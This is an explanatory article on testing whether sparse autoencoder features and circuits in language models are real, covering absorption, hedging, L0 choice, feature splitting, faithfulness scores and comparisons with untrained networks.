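# Testing whether interpretability features and circuits are real: validation batteries for sparse decompositions

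## What are phantom features and spurious circuits?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by examining its internal computations. When a language model reads a text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. To explain how the model reached an answer, researchers have to work out what those numbers represent. One widely used tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few items, called latents, from a large stock. Researchers give latents labels such as "legal language" or "deception". They also look for circuits, which are subsets of the model's components or latents, along with their connections, that supposedly carry out a behaviour.

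A phantom feature is a latent that researchers report as a feature of the model, although it comes from the data, the tool, chance or a wrong label. A spurious circuit reproduces a behaviour and scores well on the usual metrics, but the model produces that behaviour by a different path. Researchers can check for these errors with a validation battery, a set of different tests of the same claim, each aimed at a different way the claim could be wrong.

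### Superposition, the reason for the tool

Neurons are hard to interpret, even though they are the network's basic computing units and so the natural thing to label. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

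A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that the properties a network represents, called its features, outnumber the dimensions of its activations. A space of *d* dimensions has at most *d* mutually perpendicular directions, but far more that are almost perpendicular. A network could therefore give each feature its own direction, spread over many neurons, with some interference between features. The interference stays small as long as few features occur at once. This sparsity may also make it possible to work out which features produced a given activation vector.

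If that picture is right, a decomposition needs more directions than the layer has dimensions, and only a few of them should be active on any input. In *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) attribute the appeal of SAEs to their ability to separate superimposed features.

Superposition remains a hypothesis, however. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out that polysemantic neurons do not prove it, and that dictionary methods can return interpretable latents even where there is no superposition. Bricken and colleagues illustrate the first point with a single neuron that can only be on or off, and four mutually exclusive features, A to D, each of which predicts a different next word. If the neuron fires on A alone, the model's prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires on both A and B, the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training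 therefore favours a polysemantic neuron, although nothing in the model is superposed.

### From activations to a circuit

Researchers first choose a location in the model, often the output of one layer or the residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds its result. They then run a large body of text through the model and record the activations there. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons.

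Next they train the SAE. Its encoder turns an activation vector **x** into a list of latent activations, and its decoder rebuilds the vector from them:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\big)_i, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_d + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $W_e$ is a matrix of learned weights, the two **b** terms are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The number $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the activity of latent *i*, and $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction which that latent writes into activation space. All the directions together make up the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents on their 512-neuron layer. Training minimises

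$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,\lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\Big]$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises activity, and λ sets their relative weight. Researchers would like to penalise L0, the average number of latents active at once, but a count has zero slope almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't minimise it directly. They penalise the sum of the activities instead. The directions usually have a fixed length of one. Otherwise, the SAE could lower the penalty without becoming sparser by shrinking every activity and lengthening every direction to compensate. Newer designs handle sparsity differently. For example, a top-*k* SAE keeps only the *k* largest activities.

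Neither term in the loss measures meaning or depends on what later layers do with the activations. A low loss shows that the dictionary can reconstruct activations with few active features, but not that its directions are the model's own. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats that question as a separate endpoint.

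After training, a person or a language model labels each latent by reading passages that strongly activate it and writing a short description. Researchers then look for the latents that bear on a behaviour, and may do so by comparing two sets of prompts or two models. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes earlier work at OpenAI that compared a model before and after a harmful round of fine-tuning and kept the latents whose activations differed most.

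Joining latents into a circuit requires some measure of influence. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, studied how language models make verbs agree with their subjects. They fed a model pairs of inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers" and took as their metric *m* the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". The indirect effect of a latent *a* is the change in *m* when the model reads the first input while *a* takes the value it had on the second:

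$$\mathrm{IE} = m\big(x_{\text{clean}} \mid do(a = a_{\text{patch}})\big) - m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

Computing this separately for every latent would take too long, so they estimated it from gradients, kept the latents above a threshold, and did the same for the connections between them. They also kept the SAE's reconstruction error, $\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, as a separate node, because the model may depend on information that the latents miss. Other researchers trace circuits through transcoders, sparse networks that approximate a layer's input-output function.

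### The standard scores

Six measurements recur in this literature.

- Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the SAE's reconstruction reproduces.
- The auto-interpretability score records how well a language model, given a latent's written description, predicts where the latent is active.
- Sparse probing trains a simple classifier on a few latents and measures how well it detects a known property, such as the language of a text.
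- Ablation sets a component or latent to zero or to a reference value and measures the change in output.
- Steering forces a latent or direction to a chosen value and again measures the change in output.
- Faithfulness is how closely a circuit run alone reproduces the full model's behaviour.

Marks and colleagues compute faithfulness as

$$\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

where *m(C)* is the average metric with everything outside the circuit held at its average value, *m(M)* is the metric for the whole model, and *m(∅)* is the metric with every node held at its average. A circuit that matches the model scores 1. On the agreement task, about 100 nodes accounted for most of the behaviour of Pythia-70M, a very small model, and about 500 for most of that of the larger Gemma-2-2B. Circuits of neurons needed roughly 1,500 and 50,000 to account for half.

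Those figures somewhat overstate how much the latents explain. Each error node carries a lot of information, and performance fell sharply when Marks and colleagues removed the ones in the residual stream. They also left the first third of each circuit out of the score, because early layers respond to particular words and the test sentences used different ones. For close reading, they chose much smaller circuits, of 86 and 223 nodes, but each had a faithfulness of 0.21, so a circuit that a person can follow may not be one that scores highly.

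High explained variance does not show that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has found the true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a synthetic experiment with known features in which SAEs explained much of the variance but recovered few of the features.

### Two words without fixed meanings

"Phantom feature" appears to have no settled definition in the research literature. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) describes the same problem in terms of real and false discoveries, while other researchers speak of artefacts or training noise. The definition above covers all of these, so calling a latent a phantom does not identify what went wrong.

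A latent that looks suspicious is not necessarily an artifact. Many SAE latents are active on a large share of inputs, which looks like a failure because SAEs are meant to be sparse. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) removed the subspace these dense latents occupy from the model's activations and trained new SAEs on what remained. Few new dense latents emerged, which suggests that the original ones came from the activations and not from a quirk of training.

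"Spurious", by contrast, has several established uses. Marks and colleagues apply it to a signal that the model uses but should not, such as gender in a classifier of professions. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, apply it to unstable parts of a circuit, such as a "bird" neuron in a circuit for recognising crocodiles. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) warns of spurious explanations, which rest on coincidental patterns in the data or on stories that people impose. The first use is the most likely to mislead, because a classifier's reliance on gender is undesirable but real, and a researcher who finds that circuit has described the model correctly.

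### Five claims about one latent

Suppose a team trains an SAE with 16,384 latents on a chat model. It compares transcripts where the model lies with transcripts where it answers honestly, and finds that latent 4,117 is far more active during the lies. A language model reads the passages that activate this latent most strongly and labels it "deception". The team in this invented example has followed a common procedure. If it then announces "we found a deception feature", it is making at least five claims.

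One claim is that training put the feature into the model. Activations have structure even before training, because random weights already turn different words into different vectors. Latent 4,117 might fire on the word "deception" itself, which appears in the lying transcripts because the instructions ask for it. The label is then accurate in a limited sense. The direction exists in the model, its association with lying recurs in every new batch of such transcripts, and ablating it changes the answers because later layers use the instruction. But an untrained copy of the network could have yielded such a latent, so its existence is not evidence of what the model learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) provides some experimental support for this worry, finding that high auto-interpretability scores do not guarantee learned features.

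An SAE can learn a latent that doesn't match any single feature of the model. Suppose the model has separate features for false statements and hidden motives, which usually occur together, and the SAE reduces its sparsity penalty by learning one direction between them. The label "deception" would fit this latent well, since the latent would activate on lies and ablating it would change the output by removing part of both features. But the model would have no single deception variable, and a monitor built on the latent would respond only weakly to a false statement with no hidden motive. *A is for Absorption* (2024) describes the opposite error, in which a general latent fails to activate on some relevant inputs because a more specific latent activates instead.

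This matching claim is the hardest of the five to check, because nobody has a list of the model's true features. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, identify that gap as the main obstacle to measuring whether SAEs succeed, and they address it by comparing an SAE with a dictionary computed from concepts chosen in advance. The forum post *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* sets a stricter standard, under which a true feature should be a property of the model's weights, recognisable without the full dataset. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. If they are only a description, there may be no definite answer to whether a direction matches a true feature, and researchers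 would have to settle for asking whether the direction is stable and useful.

A latent can match a real feature and still have the wrong label. Suppose the model has learned a feature for situations in which one person knows something that another does not. It would be active during lies, but also during surprise parties, poker hands and detective stories. If the strongest examples happened to be lies, the describer would label the latent "deception". That label would be wrong, even though the latent's link to the lying transcripts would hold up on new data and the model's output would depend on the latent. For this reason, Lamsiyah and colleagues class a label based on selected activating examples as weak evidence. They ask for tests on unseen text that includes hard negatives, which are cases that resemble the concept but are not instances of it.

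A latent can be correctly labelled and influence the model's output, yet have no real link to the task being studied. Suppose latent 4,117 is a deception feature that affects how the model writes dialogue for a fraudster. The team now uses forty transcripts to look for latents that separate wrong medical answers from right ones. A test that lets through one irrelevant latent in a hundred would pass about 160 out of 16,384 by chance, and latent 4,117 may be among them. If so, the claim "The model gives wrong medical answers because it is being deceptive" would rest on a chance correlation. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* aims to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false findings among all reported findings.

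Finally, the output may not depend on the latent, because a model can carry information that no later computation uses. Latent 4,117 could be learned, matched to a feature, correctly labelled and reliably active during lies, yet ablating it could leave every answer unchanged. Barez and colleagues would then not call it a feature, since their definition requires causal relevance as well as prediction. The looser definition, a property the model represents, separates representation from use, which helps because different experiments test each. An ablation isn't decisive by itself, whether or not the output changes. For example, a model that ordinarily uses two redundant pathways may give the same output when one is cut.

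Lamsiyah and colleagues distinguish between recovering the right structure, describing it correctly, identifying the computation the model uses, and being useful for some task. They note that a latent can remain useful for controlling the model after its mechanistic interpretation has failed. A team that only wants to reduce a model's lying may therefore accept evidence that a team trying to explain the lying should reject.

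### Four claims about a circuit

Suppose the same team builds a circuit in which "deception" feeds a latent labelled "denial", which raises the probability of the answer "No". The circuit includes sixty other nodes and has a faithfulness of 0.85.

That number means little without scores from other circuits to compare it with. If sixty-two randomly chosen nodes also reach 0.85, the result can't be attributed to the deception latent. *MechRL* (2026), which trains agents to search for circuits, includes such a comparison in its "validity battery" because a faithful circuit can still be an artefact of the reward used in the search.

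A circuit can outperform random circuits and still be incomplete if it omits components the model uses for the behaviour. For example, the model might also copy its denial from an earlier turn, through a path that doesn't include the deception latent. Both the circuit alone and the rest of the model without it would then produce the denial. Marks and colleagues test for this by ablating the circuit and measuring the faithfulness of the rest of the model, which should ideally be 0.

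Minimality is the converse requirement that every part be necessary. A latent for polite phrasing might pass the threshold and be included in the explanation ("the model softens the lie") even though it contributes nothing. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes the usual check, which is to ablate parts of the circuit and look for a change in behaviour.

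None of this establishes that the model uses the proposed route in ordinary operation. Lamsiyah and colleagues use a three-number example to show how an intervention can mislead. Suppose input A produces the activations (2, 0, 1), input B produces (0, 0, 0), and the output is the sum of the second and third numbers, so that A gives 1 and B gives 0. The first number differs between the inputs but does not affect the output. The second can affect the output but is zero on both inputs, so the third accounts for the entire difference in output. Copying A's component along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 into B changes B to (1, 1, 0) and raises its output to 1, the same as A's. The intervention reproduces A's output by using the difference in the first number to change the second, while the third stays at zero.

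A circuit run in isolation raises the same doubt, because everything outside it is set to values that would not normally occur together. The choice of values also affects which circuit is found. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that using values from another input, known as activation patching, made good scores much easier to reach but led to unsatisfying circuits, while using averages gave more complete ones. Even so, it reports that its circuits are not fully faithful by the stricter standard of causal scrubbing, which swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the hypothesis implies that the swap should make no difference.

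### Matching tests to claims

Most of these claims should be tested against a null model, a comparison case built to lack the thing being claimed. For example, an untrained network lacks anything learned, and a random circuit lacks the proposed mechanism. Claims about the route a model takes are harder to test this way. *InterpBench* (2024) notes that a valid protocol must distinguish true circuits from false ones, but nobody knows the true circuits in the models researchers care about. It therefore builds networks with known circuits and tests the methods on those first.

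Leaving out one kind of test can change the conclusion. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) applies a checklist to an explanation of a toy circuit that identifies which of two named people a sentence refers to. The explanation met most of the criteria but included no evidence that the same circuit would emerge with a new random initialisation or a different tie-breaking rule during pruning. The reported circuit might therefore be one of several equally good candidates.

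| Claim | Kind of test | Result that counts against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Training put the latent's content into the model | Repeat the analysis on an untrained network | Similar latents appear, with similar scores |
| The direction matches one of the model's features | Plant known features in synthetic data; compare with a partly random dictionary; retrain the SAE | Planted features go missing, the random dictionary does as well, or the latent does not return |
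| The label is right | Predict activity on unseen text, including near misses and rewordings | The latent fires on near misses or misses the concept |
| The link to the task is not chance | Use fresh data and control the false discovery rate | The link disappears, or null latents show links as strong |
| The output depends on the latent | Ablate and steer, with control edits of equal size | Nothing changes, or the control edits do as much |
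| The circuit is better than chance | Score random circuits of the same size | Random circuits are as faithful |
| The circuit is complete | Ablate the circuit and run the rest of the model | The behaviour survives |
| The circuit is minimal | Ablate its parts | Some parts make no difference |
| The model takes this route | Intervene on intermediate steps and rival pathways; try the method on networks with known circuits | Intermediate steps do not respond as predicted, or the method accepts false circuits |

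## How can training a sparse dictionary produce features the model does not have?

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that only one of the two terms in an SAE's training loss, the reconstruction term, is tied directly to the model. A dictionary can therefore lower its loss by departing from the model's own features, even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

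The clearest evidence comes from toy models. Researchers invent some feature directions, add them in random combinations to make artificial activations, train an SAE on the result, and compare its latents with the original directions. This set-up favours the SAE because the features are directions that add up. But the researchers also choose which features occur together, so toy models show how an SAE can fail, not how often it fails on a language model.

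### Latents for combinations

Suppose a model represents "red" and "triangle" by two perpendicular directions of length one, $\mathbf{f}_1$ and $\mathbf{f}_2$. A red triangle produces the activation $\mathbf{f}_1+\mathbf{f}_2$. An SAE with one latent per feature rebuilds it with two activities of 1, which add 2 to the activity penalty (also called the L1 penalty). A single latent pointing halfway between the two features does the same job:

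$$\sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{\mathbf{f}_1+\mathbf{f}_2}{\sqrt{2}} = \mathbf{f}_1+\mathbf{f}_2$$

Its activity is √2, or about 1.41. The reconstruction is perfect either way, so the merged latent has the lower loss.

Red circles and blue triangles also exist, so the SAE must keep its "red" and "triangle" latents, and both must stay off when the merged latent is on. An encoder can do this. For example, if the "red" latent's encoder direction is $\mathbf{f}_1-\mathbf{f}_2$, its activity is 1 on a red circle and 0 on a red triangle. Merging therefore requires one extra latent.

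Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, argued that an SAE may leave out a rare feature to represent a common combination of two others. Suppose an SAE has three latents for three features, two of which are red and triangle. If the third latent represents the red-triangle combination, the sparsity penalty falls by about 0.59λ on every red triangle, but the SAE can't reconstruct the third feature, which adds about 1 − λ to the loss whenever that feature occurs alone. With λ = 0.1, merging gives a lower loss once red triangles are about 15 times as common as the third feature. The dictionary then includes a combination that looks like a single feature but omits a real one. Adding latents may not help, because the two merged features can occur in many different proportions, and the extra latents can go to those combinations instead.

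*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea with two pairs of features, which can be pictured as two colours and two shapes. Every input had one colour and one shape. A small network compressed the inputs into two dimensions, placing the colours at opposite ends of one axis and the shapes at opposite ends of the other, so the four combinations lay on the diagonals. Of five SAEs trained on these activations, only one found any true feature, and the latents mostly pointed along the diagonals. Anders and colleagues then varied the penalty weight and the learning rate over two orders of magnitude each, and only one setting gave a mostly correct dictionary.

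Every colour appeared with a shape, so the pairs were arguably the natural units of this data. Anders and colleagues therefore ran a version in which three quarters of the inputs contained a single feature. The SAEs found the true features more often, but still not reliably. The design also favours pairs because it has as many pairs as features. Ten colours and ten shapes would make 100 pairs from 20 features, so each pair would be rare, and Anders and colleagues expect SAEs to do better in such cases.

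Till had proposed fixing this by penalising latents whose directions are close to one another. The fix failed in this toy model. The diagonals are as far apart as the axes, so the wrong solution incurs the same penalty as the right one.

If the model represents only colour and shape, a red-triangle latent is a phantom feature that the SAE learned because the combination is common in the data. But a model could also have its own feature for red triangles, and the label "red triangle" would predict the latent's activity equally well in both cases. The merged latent for false statements and hidden motives in the "deception" example could also be a phantom feature.

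### Absorption

When one feature never occurs without another, merging needs no extra latent. Every occurrence of "short" begins with S, although many words beginning with S are not "short". The broader feature is the parent and the narrower one the child. An SAE can add the parent's direction to the child's latent and switch off the parent's latent whenever the child is present. With directions of length one, the activities are:

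| Word | Separate latents: "starts with S", "short" | After absorption: "starts with S", "short" |
|---|---|---|
| "sand" | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| "short" | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 |

Both versions reconstruct both words perfectly, but absorption uses one fewer latent on "short". *A is for Absorption* proves that the penalty falls steadily as the child's latent takes over more of the parent's direction. The proof allows that latent's direction to grow longer, which reduces the total activity on "short" from 2 to 1. If directions must have length one, the total is $(1-\delta)+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, where δ is the share absorbed. This total also falls steadily, from 2 to 1.41, as δ goes from 0 to 1.

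The accompanying toy experiments used four features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but it absorbed the parent when one feature became the child of another. Absorption was weaker when the child occurred without its parent 5% of the time. The parent's latent then had an activity of 0.67 on inputs with both features, compared with 1.00 when the parent occurred alone. Absorption also appeared in a batch top-*k* SAE, which has no activity penalty and keeps a fixed number of the largest activities across a batch of inputs. Using one latent instead of two leaves room for another, which improves reconstruction.

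The "short" example comes from a public SAE for Gemma-2-2B. Its latent 6510 looks like a detector for words beginning with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. F1 combines the share of detections that are right with the share of true cases detected, and 1 is perfect. The latent is inactive on "short", even though the model can name that word's first letter. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", is active instead, and ablating it had a far larger effect on the model's answer than ablating any other latent. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" direction from latent 1085, ablating what remained had no significant effect. The model was therefore using first-letter information that the SAE had stored in the "short" latent.

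To measure how often this happens, *A is for Absorption* starts with a linear probe for each letter, a simple classifier trained on labelled activations. It then finds the latents that detect the letter, counting an additional latent only if it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. The next step is to collect words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all of those latents are inactive. For each such word, a gradient-based estimate of ablation gives every latent's effect on the model's score for the correct letter, relative to its average score for the other letters. The word counts as a case of absorption if the latent with the largest effect leads the next by at least 1.0 and its direction has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe's. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) The rate is

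$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{cases of absorption}}{\text{words the probe classifies correctly}}$$

Every SAE tested showed absorption. The tests covered hundreds of public SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and smaller sets for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Wider and sparser SAEs had higher absorption rates.

These rates are probably underestimates. The metric misses cases where several latents share the parent's direction, or where the parent's latent stays weakly active. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has moved the letter information to a later position in the text, so ablation at the original word has little effect. Spelling is also unusually easy to test, since every word has a known first letter. A concept such as deception has no comparable labels, so we can't tell from these results how often an SAE absorbs it.

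Latent 6510 gives a distorted view of a real feature rather than a phantom feature. Its direction matches something the model represents and uses, but its activity has gaps, so a monitor that relied on it would miss some words for no apparent reason. The label "short" for latent 1085 is also misleading because it leaves out the first-letter information that the latent carries.

### Hedging

Making the dictionary narrower reduces absorption but causes another problem. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) examines features that have no latent of their own. Large language models almost certainly have more features than any SAE has latents, so some features are left out. Ideally, these features would not affect the latents.

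In the simplest experiment, an SAE had one latent for two features. The first feature occurred alone on 20% of inputs and together with the second on 5%, and the second never occurred alone. If the latent points exactly along the first feature, the SAE misses the second every time, for a mean squared error of 0.05. If the latent tilts towards the second feature by an angle θ, and the activity penalty is ignored, the error becomes

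$$E(\theta) = 0.3 - 0.2\cos^2\theta - 0.05(\cos\theta+\sin\theta)^2$$

This reaches its minimum of 0.038 at about 13°. The tilt makes reconstruction slightly worse when the first feature is present alone, but improves it by more when both are present. At that angle, the latent contains 0.24 times as much of the second feature as of the first. The SAE that Chanin and colleagues trained had a ratio of about a quarter.

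A stronger activity penalty did not prevent this, because the second feature appeared only when the latent was already active. It helped when the features were only mildly correlated and could occur separately. When the features tended not to occur together, the latent took on a negative component of the missing feature, and strengthening the penalty again made no difference.

To look for hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If the old latents contained parts of features that had been left out, those parts should move to the new latents. They measured how far the old latents' directions shifted along the new ones, compared with a copy trained equally long without new latents, and subtracted the shift along random directions. They tested widths from 128 to 65,536 latents. Hedging was much worse at 4,096 latents and below,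 but no SAE scored zero. In a case study, they added a single latent, which learned to respond to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of this new direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link style sheets.

Hedging usually distorts a real feature instead of creating a false one. The latent still mostly follows its main feature, so the examples that activate it most strongly may seem to show only that feature. But steering with the latent also adds some of every other feature mixed into it.

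### An L0 that is too low

The same mixing can occur in a dictionary with a latent for every feature if too few latents are allowed to be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built a toy model with five features, two of them present on average. They started an SAE at the correct solution and set its L0 to 1.8. Training moved the SAE away from that solution, and its latents mixed in parts of correlated features.

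A larger toy model had 50 features, with 11 present on average. An SAE trained with an L0 of 5 learned latents that mixed several features, and its mean squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary at the same L0. With only five latents active for eleven features, each latent reduces the error by including some of the features that tend to occur with its own. At an L0 of 1 or 2, the wrong dictionaries explained more than twice as much variance as the correct one.

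This undermines the common practice of plotting reconstruction against L0 and preferring the SAE design that reconstructs better at the same sparsity. In this toy model, that rule would reject the correct dictionary. Mixing of this kind may also be one reason the SAEs in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* explained so much variance but recovered so few features.

An L0 that was too low caused mixing in every latent, while one that was too high also caused mixing but left many latents correct. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter" because the two subjects rarely appear together. At moderate settings, the latents are distorted versions of real features. At an L0 of 1 or 2, they resembled the true features so little that they are better described as phantoms.

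In a real model, nobody knows the right L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it from how strongly input activations project onto the directions of unrelated latents. In a clean dictionary, most latents are irrelevant to any given input, so these projections should be close to zero. The method sorts the projections from largest to smallest and takes the value about halfway down. A lower value suggests less mixing.

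In the 50-feature toy model, the value was lowest at the correct L0 of 11. For Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, it began to rise sharply as L0 fell below about 200, and sparse probing also worked best at an L0 of about 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

An L0 of 200 is only a rough guide. In one layer of Gemma-2-2B, the measure barely changed over a wide range of higher L0 values. In another layer, some latents seemed cleaner at an L0 of 750 than at 200 and others more mixed, so there may be no single best setting. The spelling experiments suggest the same. In the earlier layers of Gemma-2-2B, the cleanest first-letter latents came from SAEs with an L0 of about 25 to 50, and rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest L0 values.

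### Splitting and tiling

A latent in a small dictionary is often replaced by several more specific latents in a larger one, which researchers call feature splitting. Some splits are harmless. For example, one SAE for Gemma-2-2B has separate latents for words beginning with lowercase "l" and capital "L", and both labels are accurate. Other splits lose the general feature. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into latents for commas, full stops and question marks, leaving no latent for punctuation in general, although that may be the category the model uses.

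Till suspects that many splits produce latents that combine features the model represents separately. In one set of dictionaries, a smaller dictionary had a latent for "the" in mathematical prose, while a larger one had a latent for "the" in complex analysis and another for "the" in topology and abstract algebra. The model may really have such fine-grained features, which the smaller dictionary summarised. Till's explanation is that the model has one feature for "the" and others for the topics, and the larger dictionary has room for more combinations of them. The split by itself is compatible with both explanations, so it cannot show whether the latents are distorted versions of real features or features the model does not have.

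There is evidence that at least some latents are composites. *A is for Absorption* describes an experiment in which a second SAE, trained on the directions of a first SAE, split an "Einstein" latent into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". Leask, Bussmann and colleagues doubt that SAEs find a unique and complete list of basic features (*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, 2025).

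Tiling is a related problem for features that are not single directions. Language models appear to represent some concepts on a circle, where the position around the circle carries the meaning. Latent activities can't be negative, so each axis needs two latents, and four are enough to reconstruct every point on the circle. But *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) found that the loss kept falling slightly as more latents divided the circle into shorter arcs, and levelled off only after dozens of latents. Each latent would respond to a real part of the circle, but a researcher who counted them as separate features would be counting divisions made by the SAE.

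Latents used for tiling are also unavailable for other features. Michaud and colleagues model the trade-off by assuming that the *i*-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and that the loss on a feature falls as $n^{-\beta}$ when *n* latents cover it. If β is greater than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of latents, *N*. If β is smaller, it grows only as

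$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

In one simulation, the most common feature was a curved surface, called a manifold, and all the others were ordinary features. A dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

Whether this happens in practice is unresolved. For hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, where every point is the same distance from the centre, Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05. This is far below the α of 0.5 to 0.7 suggested by how often latents are active in two Gemma SAEs, and the gap would imply severe tiling. But when the distance from the centre varied, as it would if a feature could be stronger or weaker, tiling stopped at roughly two latents per dimension. Michaud and colleagues consider that case more realistic. They also found few latents with nearly identical neighbours in the Gemma SAEs they examined, where extensive tiling should have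 produced many.

### What the remedies fix

The best-studied remedy for absorption is the Matryoshka SAE. Training requires the first 128 latents, for example, to reconstruct the activations on their own, then the first 512, and so on up to the full dictionary. General features tend to end up in the smallest group. This discourages absorption, because if a "starts with S" latent in that group were inactive on "short", the group's own reconstruction would be worse, since the "short" latent is in a later group. But the smallest group is in effect a very narrow SAE, so hedging gets worse.

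Hedging adds some of the child feature to what the parent's latent detects, and absorption subtracts some. Chanin and colleagues therefore gave the smaller, inner groups of latents less weight in the loss, so that the two errors would partly cancel. In a toy model with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner group gave an almost perfect dictionary. On Gemma-2-2b, they gave each group about three quarters of the weight of the next larger one. The resulting SAE did better than both a standard SAE and an ordinary Matryoshka SAE on sparse probing, splitting and a test of targeted edits. On a second editing test, meant to measure the same thing as the first, heavier inner groups scored better, and the researchers could not fully explain the difference. They expect some absorption and hedging to remain because no single set of weights suits every latent.

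*HiPACE* (2026) cites results from SAEBench, a collection of SAE tests, in which Matryoshka designs were strongest at moderate L0, but it cautions that such tests score latents one prompt or one feature at a time. *C²R* (2026) instead adds a training penalty for selecting latents inconsistently across inputs, and reports less splitting and absorption with no loss of reconstruction quality. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) disrupts the patterns of words that occur together in the training text, and reports less absorption on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. In both cases, the developers evaluated their own method. Unchanged reconstruction quality is also weak evidence that a dictionary is correct, since a wrong dictionary can reconstruct better than the correct one.

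When L0 is too low, raising it reduces the mixing that the low L0 causes, and in the spelling experiments absorption was also lower at higher L0. But raising L0 doesn't eliminate absorption, and it can't add latents for features that the dictionary has no room for. Widening the dictionary reduces hedging but increases absorption.

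## Do the same results appear when the network is untrained?

A dictionary with none of these faults could still describe structure that the activations had before training. If an analysis gives much the same results on a network with random weights, those results can't show what training added to the model.

In the best-known warning of this kind, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner in 2009 and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard brain-imaging analyses of the time found parts of its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The analyses made many comparisons without correcting for the number, so some passed by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" for any case in which a full analysis produces an explanation of a system known to lack the relevant mechanism.

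An early case in AI involved saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an input that mattered most to a network's decision. Adebayo and colleagues reported in 2018 that these maps could still look plausible after the network's weights were randomised. If a map looks as convincing for a randomised network as for a trained one, its appearance is not evidence of how the trained network decides.

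The dead salmon's responses were noise, which a correction for multiple comparisons removes. A random network's activations, however, carry real information about the words, because the network receives real text and passes it on in altered form. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows both problems in a randomly initialised copy of BERT, an older language model. Some components of its activations correlated with the sentiment of film reviews, but probably too weakly to survive the correction. A probe also predicted the sentiment better than chance, and the correction does not address that, so the probe's accuracy on a trained network has to be compared with its accuracy on random ones.

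### Trained and random Pythia models

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, which Heap, Lawson and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, makes this comparison for SAEs. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on five versions of each model:

- the trained model
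- the model with its initial weights, before any training
- a re-randomised model, with every weight drawn afresh from a normal distribution that had the mean and variance of the trained weight matrix
- a re-randomised model that kept its trained embeddings, the vectors that stand for each token (a word or part of a word) where text enters and leaves the network
- a control, which was the trained model with a new random vector for every token, so that the same word looked different each time it occurred.

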